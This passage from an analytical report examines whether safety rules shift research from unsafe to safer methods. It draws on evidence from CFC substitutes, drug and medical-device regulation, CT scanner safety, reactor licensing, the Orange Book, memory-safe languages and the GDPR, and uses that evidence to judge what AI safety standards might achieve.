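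Dugoua knows of no grant or subsidy programme dedicated to CFC substitutes. If she is right, that rules out the last obvious alternative explanation, and companies paid for the work because they expected to lose the market for CFCs and gain one for substitutes.

### A ban that needed no new research

Some governments had restricted CFCs ten years before the Montreal Protocol. In 1977, Congress banned CFCs in aerosol sprays, with the ban to take effect by 1978. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries introduced their own bans in 1978. DuPont took CFCs out of its spray products because it worried about its public image.

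Companies obeyed these binding bans, yet the number of patents and articles on the 14 substitutes barely changed. Manufacturers already had cheap alternatives, such as pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, so they could comply by changing the packaging.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the 14 molecules were candidates for foams, refrigeration and solvents. If the bans had led companies to design better pumps, Dugoua's count would not have included those designs. But her explanation is persuasive, since a company has little reason to pay for research when it can buy an existing solution. In that case, a rule can effectively remove a harmful product without redirecting research.

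The same could happen with AI. Suppose a standard requires lenders to explain why they refused a loan, and a simple scoring formula predicts repayment almost as well as a neural network. Many lenders would switch to the formula, and customers would get explanations without anyone funding new research on transparent methods.

### Did research on the old chemicals fall?

Taken literally, Cihon's claim also requires research on the old chemicals to fall. Dugoua checked this by applying the same methods to the substances the treaty restricted.

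The original treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Patents that mention these eight chemicals rose by about 2% after 1987 compared with the control group. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 14%, which is consistent with a modest decline but not a collapse. Articles on these chemicals show no clear change either.

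For the twelve chemicals that governments added in 1990, patents again show no clear change, but scientific articles fell by about 22% relative to the control group. Her text gives two larger changes, an 18% rise in patents on the original eight chemicals and a 28% fall in articles on the later twelve. The 18% matches the simple before-and-after difference, which ignores the control group, and the 28% seems to come from an error in converting logarithms to percentages. The synthetic control result for those articles is no more conclusive, because the artificial comparison fits the earlier data poorly.

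Companies cut production of CFCs by more than 80%, while the number of patents mentioning them hardly changed. Dugoua sensibly attributes this to the gradual phase-out, which gave companies a reason to stop developing new uses for CFCs but also a reason to find ways to recycle them or use less. Her patent counts cannot separate these two kinds of work, so they would include a patent on a leak-proof refrigerator even though its purpose is to keep CFCs out of the atmosphere.

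The Montreal Protocol therefore increased substitutes' share of the research, but there is no good evidence that work on the old chemicals fell outright. This is a serious problem for the literal claim that adopting safety standards shifts funding away from unsafe methods, because it is hard to think of a stronger rule than a worldwide ban on the old product.

Dugoua's study also leaves open where the additional work came from. After 1987, 566 companies patented on the substitutes. Of these, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43% of the patents. Three quarters of patent holders had never patented on the main pollutants in the control group, so the substitutes probably did not draw many researchers away from those pollutants. But a company like 3M could have funded its new work by cutting something unrelated, and Dugoua did not trace where the funding came from.

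### Power stations and cars

Rules on power stations appear to have had a similar but smaller effect. The European Union's carbon market limits emissions from power stations and factories and requires them to hold a tradable permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Dugoua summarises a study by Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre, who found that the market raised patenting on low-carbon technologies by about 10% and did not crowd out other technologies.

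Economists usually welcome an absence of crowding out, since society gets the new research without giving up the old. For Cihon's claim the result is mixed, because the shift is again only relative and no research moved away from the dirty technologies. The additional effort may have come from profits or from work that companies do not patent.

Popp studied rules on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which cause acid rain. According to Dugoua's summary, patents on reducing these emissions increased significantly after the United States, Japan and Germany passed regulations. Thijs Dekker and colleagues found more patenting in countries that signed a treaty on cross-border air pollution, though these countries may already have been keener on clean technology.

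Sulphur rules also show why it matters what a rule measures. A power station can meet a sulphur limit by cleaning its exhaust gases while still burning coal, so research on better filters makes it easier to keep using coal. An AI safety standard could have a similar effect if developers can meet it by adding a monitoring system to an opaque model.

Fuel prices are another comparison. The standard measure is *elasticity*, the percentage change in patents for each 1% change in a price. The table shows several estimates collected by Dugoua, converted to the effect of a 10% price rise.

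| Technology | Price that rises by 10% | Increase in patents |
|---|---|---|
| Energy technologies, short run (Popp) | Energy | 0.6% |
| Energy technologies, long run (Popp) | Energy | 3.5% |
| CFC substitutes (Dugoua) | CFCs | 1.4% to 2.7% |
| Clean cars (Aghion and co-authors) | Petrol | 8.4% to 9.7% |

The figure for CFCs is rough because Dugoua divided her lower estimate of the increase in patents, 135%, by a 1983 forecast that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. Still, it suggests that chemical companies were no more sensitive to prices than other industries, and much less sensitive than carmakers. Research on substitutes more than doubled because the Montreal Protocol threatened to make CFCs several times more expensive and eventually unavailable.

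If AI developers responded like the chemical companies, a standard that made opaque methods 10% more expensive would raise patenting on the alternatives by less than 3%. Even if they responded like the carmakers, the increase would be under 10%. AI investment varies so much from year to year that an effect of that size would go unnoticed without a very good control group.

Cars and chemicals also differ in how much past research holds a company back. Carmakers' earlier patents influence their later research, as Aghion's study showed. The Yale law professor Liscow sees the same inertia in energy technology as a whole and, like Acemoglu and colleagues, wants government support for clean research alongside taxes. Under the Montreal Protocol, however, the companies with the most CFC patents also held the most patents on substitutes, and apparently needed no dedicated grants.

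The similarity of the molecules probably explains this. A chemist who had spent years on CFC-12 could apply most of that knowledge to a compound that differs by one or two atoms, whereas expertise in combustion engines is much less useful for designing a battery. An AI standard may therefore need less public money behind it if more of deep learning carries over to the safer method. Researchers who make neural networks easier to interpret can use nearly all of the existing tools, while those who want to replace neural networks would have much less to build on.

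### What the successful rules had in common

The Montreal Protocol and emission rules for power stations set limits in tonnes. A company can forecast how far it will exceed such a limit, and it cannot close the gap by writing a better report. Fail-safe design in AI might allow similar limits, such as a maximum stopping distance for a robot that loses its sensors, but there is no agreed unit for how explainable a system is.

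Companies also had some idea what would replace the old technology. The substitutes for CFCs were expensive and poorly understood in 1987, but chemists could list the 14 best candidates. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation, concluded from the record of the Montreal Protocol that when governments impose new controls, substitutes will be available in good time and from several suppliers. That is reasonable for refrigerants, but it would be a gamble to assume the same for AI, where nobody can list the best candidates and there is no known way to build a fully inspectable system that does everything a large language model does.

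The third common feature is a penalty for continuing as before. Under the Montreal Protocol the penalty was loss of trade, and in the carbon market it is the price of a permit. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, carries no comparable penalty because it doesn't limit emissions or require firms to give up any technology. Most AI standards are far more like ISO 14001 than the Montreal Protocol, so the large effects in Dugoua's study are a poor guide to what such standards would do on their own.

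The Montreal Protocol offers some encouragement to people who would have to start with a weak standard. In 1987 diplomats failed to get a full ban, which the industry had lobbied against, and settled for a cut that companies thought they could manage. Dugoua argues that the research prompted by this cut lowered the expected cost of going further, which allowed governments to agree on a ban only a few years later. The initial cut worked, though modest, because it was binding from the start.

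## Did approval and liability rules steer research on drugs, medical devices and reactors?

Drugs, medical devices and nuclear reactors resemble AI more closely than refrigerants do, because the danger lies in the product itself and is hard to measure before people use it. The Montreal Protocol could limit refrigerants by the tonne, but for these products governments tend to require proof of safety before a sale or leave courts to award damages afterwards.

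### Proof that a drug works

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 180 days that the company had not shown it to be safe. After European women who had taken the drug thalidomide gave birth to babies with deformities, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the FDA's deadline and let the agency change or stop clinical trials.

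In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a single formula that nobody has sold before, so the count leaves out new mixtures and new brands of old drugs.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman modelled the number of drugs that companies wanted on the market, based on prescriptions sold and spending on doctors. In the model, companies close about two thirds of the gap between that number and the existing stock each year. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than appeared, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

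The weakness of this estimate is that the number of new drugs a year had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that fall and predicts a recovery without the amendments, but it rests on only 15 yearly observations. If the number would not have recovered, the law explains a fall of about 11 drugs a year rather than 25. The FDA made a similar objection when it argued that researchers were running out of opportunities.

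A comparison with Britain suggests that the effect was large. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. A worldwide shortage of ideas should have affected both countries, so it would not readily explain this fall. The American rules may also have reduced the number of new drugs in Britain, because most of them came from companies with large American sales, which might give up a drug in both markets if the rules made it too expensive. As Peltzman notes, this would make the comparison understate the effect.

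Peltzman counted the drugs that reached the market and did not measure research spending. A company that spent more on testing each drug could have launched fewer drugs on the same budget.

His figures also show little sign that the law changed the direction of research. Its sponsors wanted to discourage minor variants of existing drugs that companies promoted with exaggerated claims. New combinations and duplicates fell by 68%, but new chemical entities fell by 61%, so the share of launches that were new chemical entities went from about 12% before the law to 15% after it. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from effective drugs that never appeared than they saved on ineffective ones, though he did not assess safety in this article.

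An approval rule can influence the direction of research more clearly through the evidence it accepts. Budish, Roin and Williams studied cancer treatments in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research*. Cancer trials are shorter for late-stage patients than for early-stage patients or for prevention, because measuring survival takes longer when patients live longer. Patents last for a fixed term, and companies usually file for them before the trials begin. If a 20-year patent and the trials start together, a 4-year trial leaves 16 years of protected sales, while a 14-year trial leaves 6.

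Budish and colleagues found several signs that companies neglect the longer projects, and they think managers' preference for quick results may contribute alongside patents. One remedy they analyse is for regulators to accept a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for survival. This could make research on early-stage patients more attractive without banning or subsidising anything. Similarly, an AI standard that accepts the result of a two-week test would favour methods whose safety can be demonstrated in two weeks.

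### Devices that moved to lighter rules

Some of the best evidence against Cihon's claim comes from medical devices, which the FDA sorts into three classes. Class III devices generally need approval based on clinical evidence, which costs $75 million on average. Class II devices usually need only a showing of "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, which costs $24 million on average. Makers of Class I devices generally just register their facilities. The cost estimates are rough because they come from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies.

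The FDA sometimes moves a type of device down a regulatory class, as it did with soft contact lenses (Class III to Class II) and ventilator tubing (Class II to Class I). In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared changes in invention and injuries after such moves with changes in several control groups. His preferred controls are devices that the FDA never moved but that had similar numbers of patents beforehand.

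| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 140% to 337% more, depending on the controls | 62% more, but not statistically significant against the preferred controls |
| Serious injuries | No consistent change | 61% to 71% fewer hospitalisations a year |
| Safety research | Unclear | Chance of at least one patent that mentions safety roughly doubles |

The first column covers only 12 types of device, and the percentages are high partly because the starting numbers were low. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier draft, Fiedler puts the increase in patents at 15 a year from a base of eight.

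Strict approval therefore seems to keep research money out of the products it covers, which is only part of the shift from unsafe to safer methods that Cihon describes. It doesn't favour safer products, because it covers a whole type of product and burdens a safe new contact lens as much as a risky one. Rogers also found no change in patents on similar devices when the rules were eased, so there is no sign that the strict rules had been moving research to safer alternatives.

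If approval steered companies toward safety, safety research should have declined when the FDA dropped its Class II requirements, but it appears to have grown. The measure of safety research doubled. This somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the measure records only whether a device type had at least one patent mentioning safety that year. That becomes more likely whenever companies file more patents of any kind, so the 62% increase in patents could explain a good part of the doubling. The fall in injuries is not measured with patents, so the increase in filings does not exaggerate it.

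Rogers attributes the improvement to lawsuits. In the 1990s, many makers of Class II devices had substantial protection in court because they had met the FDA's requirements. When a device moved to Class I, its maker lost that protection and faced greater liability for injuring patients. Larger companies, which cannot easily escape damages through bankruptcy, became over 150% more likely to patent a safety feature, while smaller companies responded less. In 2015, the FDA also dropped its requirements for devices whose makers had no legal protection to lose, and safety did not improve.

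One reason to adopt an AI standard is that doing so strengthens a developer's defence in court. If Rogers is right, the same defence could weaken the developer's incentive to pay for safety research. The standard would then increase that research only if it required more than developers would have done under the threat of damages alone.

However, his results are a poor argument for light rules on frontier AI. The FDA chose relatively low-risk devices, most of which had been in use for a long time. Rogers estimates that safety improves only if a device has been on the market for about 30 years when it leaves Class III, or about 63 years when it leaves Class II. These thresholds come from straight lines drawn through scattered data, but the general point is plausible because engineers can design against a fault more easily once they know it exists.

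Easier approval doesn't always increase invention. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study of drug regulation, concludes that easing the rules for generic drugs discourages innovation, presumably because cheap copies reduce what a new drug can earn. How approval rules affect research depends on whether they hold back the inventor or the inventor's competitors.

Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of its kind spent 34% longer in approval than later ones, or 7.2 months. Stern estimates that such a delay adds upwards of 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, a summary of the research from the Smith School of Business, adds that the delay makes small developers less likely to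 go first, and that timely guidance from the regulator could reduce the uncertainty.

The first company to seek certification for a new kind of inspectable AI could face the same problem. Assessors would know how to examine neural networks but would have to work out what to ask about the new system, and the company would pay for the delay. A standard meant to help safer methods could therefore make them more expensive to introduce.

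### Lawsuits over implants

Liability sometimes stops useful research. In the late 1980s, serious problems with jaw implants emerged. Vitek, the leading manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Implants were a minor market for these large companies, and more and more of them stopped selling materials to implant makers.

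Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the result would reflect products that had not failed. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Implant patents by U.S. companies also fell relative to those by foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the decline came mainly from the loss of materials rather than from implant makers' fear of lawsuits.

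The suppliers' own research on polymers didn't decline, even at DuPont. Galasso and Luo found little evidence that implant makers moved their research to other devices, so total medical device research probably fell. Congress exempted the suppliers from liability in 1998, as long as they did not help design or produce the implants, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

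Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in AI and robotics, where many inventors are small and the possible harm is hard to predict. The danger is probably greatest in a small market such as robot caregivers, which a supplier could leave without losing much money. Frontier developers matter much more to the companies that sell them chips and computing power.

Lawsuits can also affect products without affecting research. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) studied leading device companies and found that, after a product liability suit, both the defendants and other companies in the same product category became less likely to launch new devices. They found no slowdown in patenting. Someone who looked only at product launches would have concluded that research had fallen.

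Other studies have linked greater liability to more research. Viscusi and Moore found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent more on research. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found fewer medical device patents in states that had reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Neither study counted safety inventions separately, so they show a change in the amount of research but not whether its direction changed.

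### The overdoses of 2009

Research on radiation scanners provides the clearest example of a change in direction. In October 2009, the FDA warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had set up its computed tomography (CT) scanner incorrectly. The *New York Times* then published more than 20 articles on the risks of medical radiation.

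In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared eight patent categories for features that reduce radiation risk, such as shielding and exposure control, with 132 categories for other features of the same kinds of machine. From 2010 to 2015, the average radiation-safety category received 1.78 more patents a year than the 1.63 Galasso and Luo would have expected, an increase of about 110%.

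Scanner companies might have taken that money from their other research, so the comparison may overstate the increase. Galasso and Luo therefore tried more distant control groups, including ultrasound machines and medical implants, and in most versions the increase was between 56% and 87%. When they also removed every company that patented in both the safety categories and implants, the estimated increase fell to 36%.

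Patents on the scanners' other features stayed at about the same level. Safety's share of the research grew, but there is no evidence that other research declined. The same pattern appeared under the Montreal Protocol, although this industry faced no ban.

Demand for safer scanners seems to have driven the shift in research. Doctors ordered about 20% fewer high-radiation procedures relative to comparable ones after 2010, while hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. No new law caused the shift. The FDA concluded that the scanner manufacturers had not broken its rules, and a bill to require certification for the staff who operate the machines never passed.

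Standards did play a part. The FDA suggested scanner improvements to the manufacturers' trade association, which published standards for features like dose displays and warnings when a scan exceeds a set level. These features needed little research and no change in how a scanner works.

The more radical change was in how scanners turned X-ray data into an image. For over 30 years, manufacturers had used a fast method called filtered back projection, which needs a high dose for a sharp picture. Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step, and can reduce the dose by up to 90%. Inventors had known of it since the 1970s but shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to compute one slice, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method. After the overdoses, manufacturers invested heavily in it, even though it was still slower and radiologists needed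 about 90 days to get used to the images.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to what Cihon had in mind, because companies put money into a safer method that had been losing to a more convenient one. It helped that buyers were frightened for themselves and their patients, that they could compare machines by dose, and that the safer method already existed. The journal version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* adds that large manufacturers did more than small ones to bring the radical method to market. A similar shift in AI might depend on the companies that already lead.

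### Reactors and the rules written around them

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use heavy water, gas, liquid sodium or molten salt. *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), by the economist Robin Cowan, tries to explain why light water became the dominant design.

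Cowan's explanation starts with the submarine reactors that Gans also discusses. The US Navy had paid for much of light water's development, so the design was far ahead when a civilian market appeared. Engineers learned from each new plant, which made the next one of the same type cheaper and less risky to order. By the time other designs were ready, light water was too well established to displace, although many experts thought it inferior. Licensing later made this lead harder to overcome but did not create it.

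The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed nearly all of the country's operating reactors under rules known as Part 50, whose general design criteria were written for water-cooled plants. One rule limits the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit if a reactor loses its coolant. That limit makes sense for a light-water reactor, but some molten-salt designs dissolve the fuel in the coolant and have no tubes. The developer of such a reactor has to negotiate which rules apply, ask for exemptions and propose substitutes before the NRC can judge whether the design is safe.

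Licensing added to the cost of developing unconventional reactors, but it is hard to say how much research money this diverted. There is no estimate comparable to Dugoua's for CFCs, and investors had other reasons to avoid new designs, since American utilities ordered very few reactors of any kind after the 1970s. The old rules also didn't completely exclude such designs. In 2020, the US Department of Energy chose a sodium-cooled and a gas-cooled reactor for initial awards of $80 million each. In December 2023, the NRC allowed Kairos Power to build a test reactor cooled by molten salt, still under Part 50.

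In 2019, Congress gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to create licensing rules that suit any reactor design. The NRC published its proposal, called Part 53, in October 2024. It sets goals, such as a maximum radiation dose for a person at the edge of the site after an accident, and lets developers show how their design meets them. In May 2025, the president ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations by November 2026. These changes are too recent to have had a measurable effect on research.

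### Outcomes and techniques

Part 50 and Part 53 illustrate two ways to write a safety rule. An outcome rule sets a result, such as the maximum dose outside a plant, and leaves the method open. A technique rule names a method or assumes one. A numerical limit can still be a technique rule. The 2,200-degree limit, for example, is precise and easy to check, but it applies to a part that only some reactors have. The FDA's test of substantial equivalence also favours existing designs, because a new device has to resemble one already on sale.

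A rule that requires a specific technique can move research money quickly because funders know exactly what will pass. But they will fund that technique even if a better one exists. If an AI standard required every neural network to come with a particular program that highlights which inputs mattered most to a decision, developers would pay for better versions of that program. They would have little reason to fund a system that people could understand without it, and such a system might even fail the standard because it had nothing to highlight.

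An outcome rule would instead test, for example, whether an independent reviewer can predict when the system will make a mistake. A developer could pass with a better explanation tool or a different kind of model. If a neural network passed, the rule would have worked as intended without shifting any money in the way Cihon describes.

Outcome rules also need a test that people trust. Scanner manufacturers could measure radiation dose, but the FDA had to decide what counts as proof that a drug works, and the cancer research suggests that this choice affects which patients companies study. Explainability still has no agreed unit of measurement. A committee that can't agree on one will be tempted to require a specific technique instead, because an assessor can check whether the developer used it.

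## What happened when rules targeted insecure or opaque software?

Governments have already written rules against insecure software and, more recently, against automated decisions that nobody can explain. The oldest is the Orange Book, which the US Department of Defense published in 1983 to grade how well a computer system protects secrets. Its top grade required a mathematical proof about the system's design, which ordinary programming could not provide. This makes the Orange Book a close precedent for a standard that disadvantages an insecure method.

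### Proof instead of testing

In the 1960s, computers began to serve many users at once, including military users with different security clearances. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how teams of official hackers seemed to break into these systems every time, even after expensive repairs. Surviving an attack didn't show that a system was secure, because the team might have lacked imagination. Major Roger Schell of the Air Force concluded that only mathematics could prove a system secure.

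*Formal verification* means describing mathematically what a program does and proving that it always has some property. For the Orange Book, that property came from a model by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula. In their model, nobody may read a file above their clearance, and no program that reads a secret file may write to a less secret one. The ban on writing keeps a program that only looks useful from copying secrets to a file its author can open.

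Bell and LaPadula showed that a system's security could be proved by induction. If the system starts in a secure state, and every permitted operation leads from one secure state to another, no sequence of operations can break the rules. An evaluator then has to check each operation instead of trying to imagine every attack.

But a proof covers only what the model includes. Suppose a secret program and an ordinary one share an unclassified file, and the system blocks changes to the file while another program is reading it. The secret program can then send the ordinary one a message by reading or not reading the file, because the ordinary program can detect when its changes fail. Designers could slow such leaks but not eliminate them.

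### How much research did the Orange Book pay for?

Much of the research funding came before the Orange Book. In 1972, a panel that Schell had commissioned proposed an $8 million research programme. Government agencies funded SRI International, a research institute in California, to design a provably secure operating system. After seven years, SRI called the system only potentially secure. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles verified 35% to 40% of a security kernel, the small core of a system that controls access to data, but never finished. The Air Force's funding ended abruptly in 1976, but in 1978 Stephen Walker launched a new programme at the Department of Defense and made verification its main technical activity.

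MacKenzie and Pottinger give no total for this spending, so we cannot tell how much the standard added. Walker was also campaigning for a centre to evaluate commercial systems, and the prospect of grades may have helped him justify the grants. The research also affected the standard, because slow progress forced its authors to weaken it. A 1979 outline had asked for proof that the program code itself was correct. Specialists could verify only two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 of them. At four lines a day, one specialist would have needed about 50 years to verify a kernel of 50,000 lines, roughly the size of one that Digital Equipment later built.

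The top grade, A1, therefore required proof of the design but not of the code. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the main theorem-proving programs, called this nonsense because programmers might write code that didn't match the proven design. Peter Neumann of SRI replied that a system changes faster than anyone can prove all of it, and that finding mistakes in the design brings the largest benefit. Both had a point. At one company, the code drifted so far from the design that the verifiers ended up deriving their specification from the code.

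The standard also diverted some research effort. Evaluators endorsed three sets of verification tools. The developers then had to convert the tools to run on Multics, a shared-computer system, just as other users were moving to stand-alone machines. Walker complained that the conversions had used up everybody's energy without advancing the technology. Endorsement also brought export controls.

### Why buyers went elsewhere

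*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists the evaluations completed each year from 1984 to 1998. The totals below include repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Grade | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control, with a record of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that users cannot override | 28 |
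| B2 and B3 | A formal model of the security policy and a more rigorous design | 11 |
| A1 | Proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to reach an A1 rating, in 1985. The original version sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over a B3 rating, so the company gave up formal proofs.

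Lipner himself cancelled a candidate for A1 when he was a manager at Digital Equipment. The company had conceived the kernel in 1981 and began full customer trials in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slow, the system could not connect to an Ethernet network, and many customers had replaced shared computers with workstations. Export rules would probably have blocked sales even to close allies.

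Building the security core of another project, LOCK, took 211,000 hours of labour, about a century of full-time work for one person. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) gladly used a mail system built on LOCK although it never completed the A1 evaluation. Smith worked on both and came to doubt how much proof could achieve. In a 90-day study of the mail system, ordinary testers found far more flaws than the formal assurance team, because the proved properties don't cover most of what a practical system does.

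Government procurement was supposed to create demand for certified systems. Officials asked for strong security in their requests for proposals, but then waived or weakened the requirement. Evaluation could take years, so a certified system was expensive and out of date when it reached the market. Buyers chose something cheaper and newer, and low sales kept the price of certified systems high. Banks might have enlarged the market, but they worried more about unauthorised changes to data than about disclosure, and they had no system of clearances like the military's.

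A 1987 government policy required agencies handling national security information to use systems rated C2. Evaluations at all grades rose from four in 1991 to 17 in 1994. But manufacturers could reach C2 with their standard products, and Lipner leaves open whether they would have added the required features anyway. Some of the effort went into compliance, such as writing design documents for evaluators that the companies' own engineers did not use. By the late 1990s, evaluated products proved no harder to attack than others.

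The Orange Book therefore gave verification some support, but there is no sign that it took money from ordinary software. Proofs of design were no more common in practice in the mid-1990s than they had been ten years earlier. The later revival of verification depended on research grants. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for formally verified software on unmanned military vehicles, and Quanta Magazine reports that the software withstood an attack by hackers.

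### Aircraft software and a captive market

Aircraft buyers can't waive certification in the same way, because an airliner without regulatory approval cannot carry passengers. Manufacturers usually get the software approved by following DO-178C, a standard from 2011. It grades each program by the worst that could happen if the program failed, and the grade determines how much testing and documentation the manufacturer must provide.

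DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, lets aviation manufacturers submit proofs in place of some tests. These manufacturers have to pay for evidence anyway, and a proof may cost less than the tests it replaces. Under the Orange Book, by contrast, a proof was an extra expense for a customer who might not care about it.

According to Booz Allen's *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy*, Airbus used Astrée, a program that can prove the absence of certain errors, on the main flight-control software of the A340 and A380. Both aircraft were in service before the supplement appeared, so it cannot have prompted the work, but the need for certification may have. That explanation fits MacKenzie and Pottinger's 1997 observation that leadership in formal verification was passing from security to safety-critical systems, with Europe much more prominent.

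One manufacturer's success with formal proof doesn't show that research funding shifted across the industry. DO-178C also doesn't penalise conventional programming. Testing is still the normal way to comply, so demand for it continued even after that manufacturer began paying for formal proof.

### Memory-safe languages spread before any mandate

Programmers have since found a cheaper way to remove one large class of security flaws. In the languages C and C++, the programmer must make sure that a program never writes beyond the memory set aside for it or uses memory it has already released. An attacker can exploit a mistake to take control of the machine. A *memory-safe* language prevents most of these mistakes by checking the program as it runs or by rejecting dangerous code beforehand.

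Java and Python have long been memory-safe, but they are often too slow for the core of an operating system. Rust does most of its checking before the program runs, which makes it a practical replacement for C. Rust began as an engineer's personal project, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, started sponsoring it in 2009. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors. Google began accepting Rust in the Android operating system in 2021.

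The NSA did not publicly urge organisations to switch to memory-safe programming languages until November 2022. In 2023, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners asked software makers to publish plans for the change, and the White House made a similar appeal in 2024. All of this was advice, with no penalty for ignoring it. In 2024, DARPA also launched TRACTOR, a programme to translate old C code into Rust automatically.

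According to Google, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and to below 20% in 2025. These figures are Google's own, cover one product, and measure flaws rather than research spending. Much of the improvement came before the official advice, so government pressure cannot explain that part. Companies switched because memory errors were costing them money and a usable alternative had become available.

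The older languages did not lose their funding either. Companies cannot quickly rewrite the enormous amount of C and C++ they depend on, and Google has paid for both extra safety checks in its C++ code and new code in Rust. A standard that required memory safety now would have an easier task than the Orange Book had, because the safer method is already in commercial use. But its effect would be only whatever it added to a shift to safer languages that was already well under way.

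### Did Europe's data protection law fund explainable AI?

Opaque software has a shorter regulatory history. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. When an organisation makes an important decision about someone entirely by computer, the law entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The preamble also mentions a right to an explanation, but it is not binding, and lawyers soon disagreed about how much an organisation had to reveal.

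Publications on explainable AI climbed steeply from about 2017. That timing fits the GDPR and DARPA's explainable AI programme equally well. DARPA planned the programme in 2015, invited proposals in August 2016 and funded research teams from 2017 to 2021. LIME, one of the best-known tools for explaining a model's predictions, appeared in February 2016, two months before the EU adopted the GDPR. Neural networks had also become much more capable since 2012, which gave researchers more opaque systems to explain and more reason to explain them.

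No published study seems to separate the law's effect from the effects of these other causes. A control group would be hard to find, since the GDPR also covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe, and researchers everywhere read the same papers. The publication counts therefore can't support the claim that the law increased the research, although they don't rule it out.

The law clearly influenced some of the work. In 2017, Sandra Wachter and two colleagues proposed *counterfactual explanations* with the GDPR in mind. A bank using their method might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £3,000 higher. The explanation is useful to her, and the bank can produce it without knowing how its neural network works inside.

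In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain in understandable terms how it used someone's data to reach a decision, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. On that reading, a company can comply and still fund its opaque model.

### Privacy law and the direction of AI patents

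The GDPR may also affect AI research by restricting how companies collect and use personal data. These restrictions make the data a more expensive input, much as Hicks imagined for labour, and a company cannot avoid the cost by adding an explanation at the end.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to estimate that the GDPR led EU firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less data processing than comparable American firms. These figures cover business computing in general, so they show that the law was costly enough to change companies' behaviour, but not that it changed research.

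The best evidence on how rules affect research comes from *Data-Biased Innovation*, a University of Oxford working paper by Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024). They classified AI technologies by how much data each needs and examined patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021. To estimate the GDPR's effect, they compared applicants with different levels of exposure to EU markets. After the GDPR, the more exposed applicants filed more patents on methods that save data and fewer on methods that need a lot of it.

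This fits Cihon's literal description better than the Montreal Protocol does, since patents on the chemicals that treaty restricted hardly changed. Here the disfavoured method appears to have declined among the affected companies. But Frey and colleagues counted patents, not budgets, and firms based in the EU accounted for most of the change. Across all countries, AI research had moved strongly the other way during the 2010s, from data-saving to data-intensive methods.

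They also find that the GDPR seems to have reduced AI patenting in the EU overall and strengthened the position of established companies. Some of the money that left data-intensive methods may therefore have left European AI research altogether. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) likewise argues that AI innovation fell in the countries the law covers. According to a summary by the Bay Area Council, a business association (*International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*), the paper estimates that these countries had 10.8% fewer AI patents than unaffected countries, after allowing for earlier differences.

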